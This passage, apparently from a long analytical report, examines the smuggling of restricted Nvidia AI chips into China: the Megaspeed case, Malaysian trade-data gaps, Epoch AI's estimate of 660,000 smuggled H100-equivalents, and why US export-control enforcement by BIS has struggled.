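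Super Micro told the newspaper that it did not do business with the linked companies, so its servers probably reached them through someone else. Its sales records should show who first bought each server. If the buyer was Megaspeed, or a company buying for it, the case that Megaspeed was a route into China would be much stronger. Singapore's police have been trying to get information from Super Micro for their own investigation since at least July 2025. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says the company's cooperation was limited and that repeated requests to US authorities had brought little help.

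The quantities are also very different. If each of the 400 servers held eight GPUs, they held about 3,200 in total, around 6 per cent of the 50,000 that Nvidia could not find. Even if all of them had come from Megaspeed, nearly all of the GPUs missing from the audit would still be unaccounted for.

A much larger allegation against Huang is less well supported. Two people who know her told The Information, a technology news site, that she helped arrange at least US$7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Grunewald, who repeats the claim, says it is unclear how much of this overlaps with Megaspeed's purchases. Megaspeed imported about 136,000 GPUs and Nvidia located 86,000 of them, so if those figures are right, at most about 50,000 of the 240,000 chips could have come from Megaspeed.

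The Information also cited people familiar with a related Chinese company, who said Megaspeed either rented its chips out from Southeast Asia or shipped them into China. This is the most direct public claim that Megaspeed itself moved hardware. But the sources are anonymous, and the wording does not show how many chips went to China or when.

### Alice Huang, Jensen Huang and the checks on Megaspeed

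Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, is a Hong Kong resident and is not related to Jensen Huang. Media reports cited by AsiaOne say she stepped down as Megaspeed's managing director in November 2023 after eight months. Megaspeed says she left the company on 30 August 2025, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left The Company in August 2025* (2026), another Reuters story. Singapore's police investigated her as chief executive, chairperson and one of the company's key controllers, so she evidently kept control long after she gave up the managing director title.

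US intelligence officials believe she gathered information for China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denies it, and *What Is Megaspeed?* (2026) notes that there is no public proof. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says its police did not investigate her for espionage. Whether she was a spy has little bearing on where Megaspeed's servers are. Her relationship with Nvidia's chief executive matters more here, because Nvidia was both Megaspeed's supplier and its auditor.

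Nvidia officially approved Megaspeed within four days of its creation, according to Free Malaysia Today, which must be referring to the company's 2023 relaunch. Grunewald identifies the approval as the Cloud Partner designation and calls the speed puzzling. Four days is not long to establish who owns a former games company and who its customers will be. The designation would have reassured a server maker doing its own checks, though it was not an export licence.

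Grunewald, citing Bloomberg, writes that when Alice Huang was held up in Singapore in 2025, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce Department officials investigating Megaspeed and asked what was going on. Citing The New York Times, Grunewald adds that the Justice Department later took over the case. The order of events does not prove that the lawyer's inquiry led to the transfer, and a company would naturally want to know why officials were investigating one of its biggest customers. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025.

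Jensen Huang called his dealings with Alice Huang "completely normal and not unusual" in the same interview in which he vouched for the count. About ten days later he admitted to an affair with her, and Nvidia's board opened an independent inquiry into reports that foreign intelligence had targeted him. He resigned, and the board brought him back less than two weeks later, on 23 November. The Commerce Department posted its decision to blacklist Megaspeed a few hours later, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

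The affair makes the personal assurance from Nvidia's chief executive much less credible, because he had a private reason to want the customer's GPUs to be found, in addition to the company's commercial one. It does not show that Nvidia's staff miscounted or that he interfered with their work.

In his opening statement at a closed-door questioning by US lawmakers on 1 December, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had complied with export controls and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them, according to The Straits Times. That defence depends on what Nvidia believed about Megaspeed and how hard it had tried to check the company before selling to it.

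## How large is the whole flow?

Nobody has a count of the restricted chips that reach China, but several researchers' central estimates are in the hundreds of thousands for 2024 and 2025. The 50 shipments that C4ADS found probably held a few hundred chips.

| Measure | Approximate value | Relative to the 50 shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Servers seized in Malaysia, October 2026 | US$12.2 million | 0.9 times |
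| Servers seized in Malaysia, June 2026 | US$13 million | About the same |
| One Chinese company's order for H100 servers | US$120 million | 9 times |
| Smuggled chips sold in China in three months of 2025 | US$1 billion | 75 times |
| Gap in Malaysia–China server statistics, 2024–25 | US$3.2 billion | 240 times |
| Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling, 2024–25 | US$15 billion | 1,100 times |

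The last value is a rough conversion, because Epoch AI estimates chips and computing power rather than money. Its central estimate is 466,000 chips, which would cost about US$15 billion at US$31,000 each, the average price implied by Epoch AI's entry for the Super Micro case.

### Single deals and seizures

In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers, declared as ordinary computer components, in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) values the AI chips inside at 52.9 million ringgit, or about US$13 million. Four months later Malaysia stopped another US$12.2 million of servers, falsely declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Those servers were being shipped from one Asian country to another,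 so China is a plausible but unconfirmed destination.

Each of the two seizures was worth about as much as everything C4ADS found in three years. A search of customs descriptions for "H100" or "A100" would have missed both.

Some orders are much larger. In *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry*, Liu describes an electric appliance company in eastern China that ordered 300 servers, each with eight H100s, from a chip broker in Malaysia instead of an authorised distributor. The order cost US$120 million, or US$50,000 per chip. According to a passage about the deal quoted by Epoch AI, the order was big enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, who wanted to see that the equipment was properly installed.

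The Financial Times found that dealers sold about US$1 billion worth of smuggled Nvidia chips in China in the three months after the United States tightened its export controls in April 2025. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Epoch AI estimates that this sum represents roughly 24,000 chips, more than half of them B200s. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost US$400 million, about 30 times the value of the 50 shipments.

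The US$1 billion is what buyers in China paid. If they paid the 50 per cent premium that the Financial Times reported for B200 racks, the same goods would have cost about US$670 million in the United States.

Nvidia told the newspaper that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". It also called data centres built from smuggled products "a losing proposition", because it supports only authorised products. Lack of support gives buyers a reason to prefer legal chips, but it is little help in estimating how many smuggled chips they accepted when they could not get legal ones. Nvidia's statement about evidence was soon out of date, because Hao Global's owner pleaded guilty to smuggling H100s and H200s that October.

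### The gap between Malaysian and Chinese records

When a server goes from Malaysia to China, Malaysia should record an export and China should record an import of about the same value. Economists compare the two sets of records, a method called mirror statistics, to look for trade that one side has missed. Juniewicz did this for Epoch AI in September 2026, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded US$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only US$0.6 billion of exports, a gap of US$3.2 billion.

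Smuggling could produce such a gap, because the exporter in Malaysia has a reason to misdescribe the goods, while the importer in China breaks no local law and so has no reason to misdescribe them.

Lawful trade can also produce a gap. Juniewicz calls the pattern "consistent with" more than US$3 billion of smuggled chips, which is weaker than saying smuggling caused it. The figures also cover servers in general, including many that need no US licence.

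Resale through Singapore or Hong Kong is the most plausible innocent explanation for the gap. United Nations guidelines ask countries to record imports by country of origin and exports by last known destination. Suppose a Malaysian factory builds an ordinary server and sells it to a trader in Singapore, who resells it to a customer in Shanghai. Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China records an import from Malaysia, so the server adds to the gap even though nobody has lied. The same happens if the trader is in Hong Kong, which has its own trade statistics.

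Malaysia has the factories to make servers on this scale. Wiwynn, a Taiwanese server maker, began mass-producing server racks in Johor, the state next to Singapore, in 2023, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2025). Super Micro's new plant in Johor began shipping by the end of 2024 and can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. If an ordinary rack cost US$100,000, that plant alone could produce US$3.2 billion worth of racks in less than seven months. Some of the servers could have lawfully contained Nvidia chips, since the H20 needed no licence until April 2025.

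Capacity does not show where the racks went, though, and routing alone should not create a gap. A factory in Johor that knows its customer is in Shanghai should name China as the destination, even if the goods leave from Singapore's airport. This explanation works only if a trader stood between the factory and the customer, or if the factory did not know where its servers were going.

Recording imports by origin can also leave smuggled servers out of this comparison. A server assembled in Taiwan and smuggled through Kuala Lumpur still counts as Taiwanese in origin, so it is not part of the US$3.8 billion if China's figure follows the guidelines and the importer declares the origin honestly. The gap could therefore include lawful servers from Johor and omit smuggled ones from Taiwan, so it is neither a minimum nor a maximum for smuggling through Malaysia.

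The Chinese figure is more than six times the Malaysian one, and differences in valuation explain little of that gap. Countries usually include international freight and insurance in import values and not in export values, but for goods this expensive the difference should be a few per cent. Even if every exporter declared the cost price and every importer declared a price 50 per cent higher, US$0.6 billion of exports would become only US$0.9 billion of imports.

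Tariff codes could have a larger effect on the trade figures. Complete servers and computer parts have separate codes, so a consignment can leave Malaysia as parts and enter China as servers. The shipment seized in June would have done this if it had got through and the Chinese importer had described it correctly. A clerk could also choose the wrong code by mistake. Figures for Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in March 2025 vary with the category used. The Economist gives almost US$2 billion for GPUs, while TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives US$2.4 billion for computer systems.

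Other trade figures can distinguish between these explanations. If tariff codes caused the gap, Malaysia would have recorded far more exports of computer parts to China than China recorded as parts imports. If traders were reselling Malaysian servers, Malaysia's server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong would be unusually high. If H20 servers made up much of the gap, it should have shrunk after April 2025.

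The gap by itself is good evidence that Malaysia's records miss a great deal of its server exports to China, but weaker evidence that the missing trade was illegal.

Malaysia's GPU imports are a worse guide to smuggling than this gap, although commentators often cite them. Malaysia imported US$6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, compared with US$4.88 billion in all of 2024. TrendForce attributes these figures to a post on X that cites official Taiwanese data. Even if the whole US$3.2 billion gap consisted of restricted chips, it would equal only 28 per cent of the US$11.3 billion imported over those sixteen months, and including the rest of 2025 would lower the share further. Many of the GPUs presumably stayed in Malaysia, where Microsoft and Alibaba were opening data centres.

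### Is 0.4 per cent a detection rate?

The US$13.4 million that C4ADS counted equals about 0.4 per cent of the gap, but that percentage is not the share of smuggled value that customs records reveal.

The 50 shipments C4ADS found are probably not a sample of the missing trade. C4ADS looked for declared exports, and a server that Malaysia recorded as an export to China would normally be part of the US$0.6 billion. The gap consists of servers that Malaysia did not record that way, so a search of its records of exports to China could not have found them.

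The two figures also cover different routes and periods. The US$13.4 million includes shipments through Vietnam and India, shipments to Hong Kong, and shipments from 2023. Excluding these would make it an even smaller fraction of the gap, while excluding lawful servers from the gap would make the fraction larger.

### How Epoch AI reaches 660,000

Epoch AI's main estimate, published in April 2026, is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This estimate does not depend on the Malaysian figures, which Epoch AI published five months later. An H100-equivalent expresses a mix of chips as the number of H100s with the same computing capacity. Analysts convert a chip by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, so an A100 counts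 as about 0.3 and a B200 as roughly 2.5.

The median estimate would amount to about a third of China's AI computing power. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would provide most of it.

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimates the total at both points and combines the results. For the supply-side estimate, it compiled indictments and investigative reports about diverted or missing chips.

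| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed's missing chips | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 28,000 | 28,000 |

Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the computing power. Neither is settled: only one Super Micro defendant has pleaded guilty, and Nvidia has since said that it identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. Epoch AI allows for such doubts before it scales the list up. A simplified version of the calculation, with one middle value for each uncertain number, goes like this:

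1. Discount the two biggest cases. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of Super Micro's US$2.5 billion of servers went to China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking the middle of each range reduces the list to about 189,000 H100-equivalents.
2. Multiply by 0.8, because some allegations will prove false or exaggerated. This leaves about 151,000.
3. Divide by 0.25, on the assumption that journalists and authorities have detected a quarter of the traffic. The result is about 605,000.

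Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range (a Monte Carlo simulation) and gets a median of about 530,000.

The detection rate affects the estimate most. The simplified calculation gives 1.5 million at a rate of 10 per cent and 190,000 at 80 per cent. That range almost matches Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for this half of the model, which is 180,000 to 1.6 million. Removing Megaspeed from the list would only lower the result from 605,000 to about 430,000.

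Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI used research on other offences. Authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud, which Epoch AI considers better comparisons than drug smuggling. It also argues that catching repeat offenders reveals their earlier shipments, so investigators can detect much more of the trade than they intercept. This is reasonable, but the estimate depends largely on Epoch AI's choice of comparison. The main text gives a detection rate of 10 to 80 per cent, but a note gives 10 to 60.

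At a 25 per cent rate, the simplified calculation implies that about 450,000 H100-equivalents reached China unreported. That would take roughly four more schemes the size of Super Micro's, or about 250 the size of Hao Global's. Four more large schemes would be hard to hide, because somebody has to order, store and pay for billions of dollars' worth of servers. Hundreds of smaller ones seem easier to miss, but all of them would need suppliers. A mix of large and small schemes is more likely than either extreme.

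### The evidence from dealers

Epoch AI estimates the Chinese end of the flow by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that more than 70 distributors were active on online marketplaces, and it spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found a similar number a month later. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, when less reporting was available. It generally assumes that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher upper limit for the months when the US restricted the H20.

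The midpoints of the 2024 ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips per dealer, or roughly 120,000 chips sold through dealers. Some end users arrange their own imports instead. Epoch AI estimates that dealers handle about 82 per cent of the trade, which raises the estimated total to nearly 150,000 chips.

Sales per dealer are the weak point of this estimate. Many of the sellers in the Wall Street Journal's investigation had dozens of chips a month, or several hundred a year, but Gate of the Era sold almost US$400 million worth in a few months. A handful of dealers that large could outsell all the others, so the total depends on how many there are. Over both years, this half of the model gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

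Epoch AI averages the random draws from the two halves, giving more weight to the diversion cases. Averaging narrows the interval, so the combined lower limit of 290,000 is higher than that of either half.

That would be fair if the errors in the two halves were independent, but the halves share evidence. Five cases on the diversion list also appear in the resale evidence, including the US$120 million order through Malaysia. Both halves also rely on what reporters found, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

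The Malaysian gap provides a rough check on the central estimate of 660,000, using a different kind of evidence. At the Super Micro case's price and mix of chips, US$3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or about 120,000 if the Chinese import values included a 50 per cent smuggling premium. Even if the whole gap was smuggled chips, it would account for only 18 to 27 per cent of the estimate. The rest could have come through Thailand, Singapore and the other places that appear in US court cases, so the check neither confirms the estimate nor makes it implausible.

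Epoch AI's other work is at least consistent with the estimate. An October 2026 analysis of customs records, listed on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, puts China's share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 at about 10 per cent, including chips that China makes itself. A third of that is about 3 per cent of the world total, the same share that the April estimate gives for smuggled chips.

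### Earlier estimates

In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged that chip smuggling was still fairly small but expected larger operations to follow. Its later paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a 90 per cent interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, built on that figure to make an estimate that included 2025.

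Epoch AI compared these results with its own. The figures in brackets are the estimates' ranges.

| Quantity | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000), Grunewald and Fist | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000), ChinaTalk | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), Grunewald and Fist | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
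| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips, because they are based on different mixes of chip models. Epoch AI assumes that about 83 per cent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, compared with 67 per cent in the CNAS estimate. It also assumes that Blackwell chips made up about half of the 2025 total. The Financial Times described the B200, a Blackwell chip, as the most sought-after chip on the black market, and the B200 also appears in the Super Micro indictment. On Epoch AI's figures, the number of smuggled chips grew by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their computing power tripled.

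The three estimates agree, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from the CNAS paper. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the error could affect all three estimates. Epoch AI's main new evidence is the diversion cases.

Later accounts sometimes quote these numbers without specifying the unit. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, equivalent to one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026. This fits Epoch AI's count of 466,000 actual chips. ChinaTalk's similar estimate of 452,000 is in H100-equivalents and represents considerably less computing power.

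### Smuggled and rented chips together

None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Grunewald concluded in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together "probably make up almost half of China’s AI compute". On Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, smuggled chips alone would be about a third. If "almost half" means 45 to 48 per cent, and nothing else had changed since the end of 2025, Chinese companies would be renting another 300,000 to 450,000 H100-equivalents abroad.

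That conversion is crude because China's legal supply and its rentals both changed during 2026. Grunewald's figure is useful for judging how much restricted computing power Chinese developers can use, whether the chips are in China or abroad. It does not measure lawbreaking, because US rules generally allowed the rentals.

A chip can count as both smuggled and rented. Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. The distributor had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller, according to Grunewald. Moonshot disputes the filings. If the filings are right, the servers belong in both categories, and adding the two totals together could count them twice.

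Licensed sales have been small by comparison. Grunewald estimated that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since the US agreed in December 2025 to allow their sale. Each counts as one H100-equivalent, so those sales supplied about one-sixteenth as much computing power as smuggling did over the previous two years, according to Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling.

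## Why have US controls struggled to stop transshipment?

BIS widened its licence requirement in October 2023 partly to stop transshipment. On Epoch AI's central estimate, smugglers still moved about 466,000 restricted chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

Ordinary buyers in Malaysia, India and Singapore still needed no licence, so US enforcement there depends on catching the chips when they are shipped onward. That shipment starts outside the United States and often involves an exporter that has never dealt with a US official.

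### A small agency

BIS received US$235 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. About half went to its enforcement unit. Prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme got servers worth more than four times the unit's share into China in under a month.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
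|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | US$191 million | US$235 million | US$450 million |
| Enforcement unit | US$86 million | US$122 million | US$301 million |
| Posts in the enforcement unit | 247 | 299 | 669 |

The 2024 figures are from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025), which also put the average agent's workload at 26 cases and 19 leads. The later enforcement figures are from *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), testimony in which the head of BIS told Congress that the agency's enforcement resources were "spread too thin".

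The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide US$414.2 million for 2027, but Congress had not finished any such bill by the end of November. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quotes a senator who expected another stopgap until February or March, which would normally hold spending at existing levels.

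The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also has to divide its resources between chips and the other goods it polices. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists convictions over firearms for Mexico, aircraft parts for Venezuela and a machine tool for Russia. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that BIS grew from 403 funded posts in 2013 to 585 in 2024. But BIS used its most recent increases mainly to enforce controls on Russia and to set up an office for the security of communications technology.

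### Checks abroad

Export control officers, the BIS agents posted to US embassies and consulates, do most of the overseas checks. They visit companies to confirm that a buyer is genuine or that goods are where they should be. BIS had 12 of these officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). By July 2026 it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65.

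Kessler did not say where the 25 work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's undated *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven posts, six of them in East, South and Southeast Asia: two in Beijing and one each in Hong Kong, Taipei, New Delhi and Singapore. According to the bureau's *ECO* page, the Singapore office also covers Malaysia, Vietnam, Thailand, Indonesia, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand. If the list is still accurate, one officer is responsible for most of the transit countries in the US court cases.

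BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. Its 12 officers abroad did about 88 per cent of them, or roughly 135 each, which is between two and three a week. These checks cover every kind of controlled product. Malaysia alone imported US$6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, enough to buy about 23,000 servers at the price EarthMade Computer paid.

The task is less hopeless than that comparison implies, because one visit can cover many servers. Super Micro's auditors recorded 2,107 at a single buyer's storage sites. An officer in Singapore could probably visit the region's largest data centres every year, but not the many small resellers, which may keep their stock for only a few days.

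The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that BIS carried out or planned 174 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, against almost 1.8 million exports. That is about one check for every 10,000 exports, although most of those exports would have been much less sensitive than an H100. The export total covers only shipments from the United States, so it leaves out chips that reached Hong Kong from Malaysia or Vietnam.

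The auditors' more damaging finding was that BIS had not completed or followed up on some of the checks it had approved. Of the 642 checks approved between 2020 and 2024, 99 were still open in its tracking system. Officers had never carried out 23 of them. They had made most of the other 76 visits, but staff had not closed the files, and half of those files had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, BIS had failed to put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on its watch list.

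BIS managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors. The tracking system could not send reminders, so supervisors had to open each record to see whether it was overdue. A month earlier, in an audit of controls on Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) had found weaknesses in how BIS chose which high-risk shipments to check.

BIS is asking for more money, which gives it a reason to describe itself as overstretched. Audits by the inspector general, who has less reason to do so, suggest that poor management wasted some of the capacity BIS already had. GAO adds that BIS has no long-term workforce plan, which makes it hard to judge whether 669 enforcement posts would be enough.

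More inspectors would not have solved every case. A US officer visited in the Super Micro case, but prosecutors say the defendants had prepared replica servers. BIS officials inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, but the US government took another 17 months to blacklist it.

### Authority without police powers

The US government claims authority over a restricted chip wherever it goes, but a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) officer in Kuala Lumpur needs the Malaysian government's consent to inspect a company's warehouse. Although the officer is a law-enforcement agent in the United States, they work in Malaysia as a member of the embassy and cannot force the company to let them in or arrest anyone who refuses.

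If a foreign government blocks a check, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes it harder for the company to buy US-controlled goods. According to a legal briefing on JD Supra, BIS uses the list for companies it cannot verify for reasons outside the US government's control. BIS can go further and add a company to the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed.

These penalties work best against a company that wants to keep buying. A cloud provider with thousands of GPUs needs replacement parts and newer models, so losing its suppliers could ruin it. A trading company set up for one order has little to lose, and its owners can register another. In the Thai case, one of the accused allegedly returned to the same seller within months under a second company's name.

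US authorities find it hard to fine or imprison offenders abroad. A reseller in Malaysia or Vietnam may have no US office or bank account to seize and no US staff to arrest. One of the three Super Micro defendants is still at large, and US prosecutors have not charged the Southeast Asian company that bought the servers.

The limits of US jurisdiction also affect which schemes become public. In four of the six US prosecutions described earlier, the company that dealt with the supplier was American. Smugglers may well prefer to buy inside the United States, but prosecutors are also more likely to bring cases where they can search offices and arrest people. A scheme run entirely between Taiwan, Malaysia and Hong Kong might never lead to an indictment.

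C4ADS blames gaps in "jurisdictional coordination" and wants BIS to work more closely with governments in the region. The Megaspeed case supports this. Part of the difficulty there was on the American side, since Singapore's police said their repeated requests to US authorities had brought little help. Transit countries also have their own laws on strategic goods, which do not always match US rules.

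### What the first seller has to know

A company that sends an H100 from Malaysia to Hong Kong without a licence can face a US civil penalty even if it did not know the rules. But the server maker that sold the H100 to a Malaysian buyer six months earlier did not need a licence for that sale, so it is generally liable only if it acted with "knowledge" that a violation had occurred or was about to occur.

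US export regulations define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards what it has learned or deliberately avoids learning more. A sales manager who hears that a customer's servers are going to Shenzhen and asks the customer not to put it in writing would find it hard to claim ignorance.

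Criminal cases are harder to prove because prosecutors have to show beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully, which generally means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. An individual can go to prison for up to 20 years if convicted.

Each resale makes it harder to show what the first seller knew. Suppose a server maker sells servers to a distributor. The distributor sells them to a reseller in Penang, which sells them to a trading company that ships them to Hong Kong. The server maker's files contain the distributor's order and perhaps a certificate naming the reseller. To prove the server maker knew the servers were going to China, investigators need evidence that it received some sign of this, such as an email or an odd delivery address. The most incriminating documents are held by the trading company, which is the hardest company for US investigators to reach.

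The knowledge standard gives sellers a reason not to enquire too closely, because they might learn facts that would make the next sale a violation. The rule against deliberate avoidance is meant to prevent this, but enforcing it requires investigators to prove what the company suspected. BIS published guidance on preventing chip diversion in May 2025, which should make it harder for sellers to claim they did not recognise the warning signs.

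It is difficult to judge how much the knowledge standard has protected sellers in practice. In testimony in July 2026, Kessler listed three landmark civil settlements, with Applied Materials, Cadence Design Systems and Bosch, none of which concerned the sale of AI chips. The two largest were for exports that Applied Materials (US$252 million) and Cadence (US$95 million) had made themselves, so BIS did not have to trace what they knew through a chain of resellers. But investigations of chip sellers may still be under way, and some sellers were probably deceived.

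### The money

An appliance company ordered H100 servers through a Malaysian broker at US$50,000 per GPU, while EarthMade paid about US$35,000 per GPU in California, assuming its servers held eight each. The difference suggests a premium similar to the 50 per cent that the Financial Times reported for B200 racks in China, though the comparison is rough because the models may have differed.

A 50 per cent premium is large compared with the penalties. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), testimony to Congress by the BIS official in charge of enforcement, gives the maximum civil penalty as twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about US$374,000, whichever is higher. Peters said this was too little to deter violators.

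Suppose a dealer buys a server for US$300,000 and sells it in China for US$450,000. The profit is US$150,000 before expenses, and the maximum civil penalty is US$900,000, six times the profit. Smuggling still makes money on average if the dealer pays that penalty on fewer than one sale in six.

The calculation leaves out transport costs, seized goods and the risk of prison, which all make smuggling less attractive. But it also assumes that BIS catches the dealer, imposes the maximum penalty and collects it. For a Hong Kong dealer with no US assets, the chance of paying is probably well below one in six.

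Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), estimated that the profits from three smuggling cases reported in 2024 exceeded BIS's annual enforcement budget. They write that buyers in China want Nvidia's chips because they perform better than the chips legally available there, are more plentiful, and have more mature software. They add that earlier smuggling of US technology to China rarely led to penalties.

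The trade is legal in China, so the risk mostly disappears once the chips arrive. Steve Burke of Gamers Nexus, who filmed people in the trade, described one of them on the ChinaTalk podcast. The man ran a small trading company alone and did not know which cards the United States had banned. He had to ask Burke about the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card.

Schneider compared the trade with fentanyl trafficking. Fentanyl is illegal in the United States, so American police pursue the sellers as well as the smugglers. Chinese police make no equivalent effort against Nvidia dealers, so US enforcers have to stop a chip before it reaches China. Once it arrives, buyers can use it openly for years.

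The difference in price best explains why the trade recovers after arrests. A prosecution removes one group of smugglers, but anyone willing to replace them can still profit from that difference.

### Changing rules on what China may buy

The US government has made several changes to its rules on which chips China may have. BIS's annual report for fiscal 2025 lists restricting the H20 among the year's achievements, although the government had allowed H20 sales to resume before that fiscal year ended.

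Closing a legal channel can push buyers towards an illegal one. The Financial Times found in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* that several Chinese distributors began selling B200s in May 2025, shortly after the US government restricted the H20. The timing is consistent with buyers switching to smuggled chips, but the B200 is also newer and far more powerful than the H20, so dealers would probably have offered it as soon as they could get it. Comparing B200 sales before and after July, when the H20 became available again, would be a better test of whether the restriction increased smuggling.

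Relaxing the rules, as BIS did for the H200 in January 2026, makes violations harder to identify. Before then, an H200 in mainland China was strong evidence of a violation. Now it may have arrived under licence, so investigators have to establish when it arrived and who was allowed to use it.

Frequent changes to the controls may also make it harder to persuade other governments to help. Malaysian officials might hesitate to spend money and political goodwill on stopping a chip that Washington could allow into China the following year. According to *BIS Export Controls*, a review by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for exporting American AI hardware to all countries willing to join a US-led alliance and for stronger enforcement against diversion. The first goal makes the second harder, because each new lawful buyer abroad is another company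 for BIS to check.

Still, policy reversals cannot explain how the smuggling began, because Washington was steadily tightening the rules at the time. The alleged EarthMade exports took place in 2023 and 2024, and the owners of ALX Solutions founded their company soon after the first controls.

### Nvidia's position

In 2025 Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of diversion and argued that data centres built with smuggled hardware made no commercial sense without its support. Jensen Huang also cited the hardware's size. Burke recalls him arguing that a Grace Blackwell system, one of Nvidia's largest, is too big to fit in a pocket.

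The risk of running chips without access to Nvidia's engineers or replacement parts probably keeps some Chinese companies out of the black market. A large AI cluster contains thousands of parts that have to work together, and a fault can hold up an expensive training run.

The lack of support from Nvidia is less of an obstacle for smaller buyers. Burke visited a repair shop in China that fixes restricted GPUs and increases their memory. According to Burke, the part that fails is usually a cheap component on the board rather than the processor, so a local technician can often save the chip. Dealers and repair shops can provide some of the support Nvidia withholds, though a shop that repairs single cards could not necessarily keep a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs running.

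The argument that racks are too large to smuggle is weaker, because a rack can be shipped in a crate. Burke says that staff at a testing company in Taiwan showed him Grace Blackwell systems and told him they were going to China after testing. They did not let him film, so the story rests on his account.

Burke asked nearly everyone he interviewed whether Nvidia knew about the trade and wanted to control it. Four or five answered with the same Chinese idiom, "open one eye and close the other". Dealers' opinions are not evidence of what Nvidia's managers knew. Critics also argue that Nvidia has less reason than the government to investigate, because it earns the same from a chip whether the buyer keeps it in Malaysia or sends it to Shanghai.

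A chipmaker's review helped to stop the US$170 million Thai order, and that chipmaker was almost certainly Nvidia. The New York Times found no evidence that Nvidia had directly supplied the dealers in Chinese markets.

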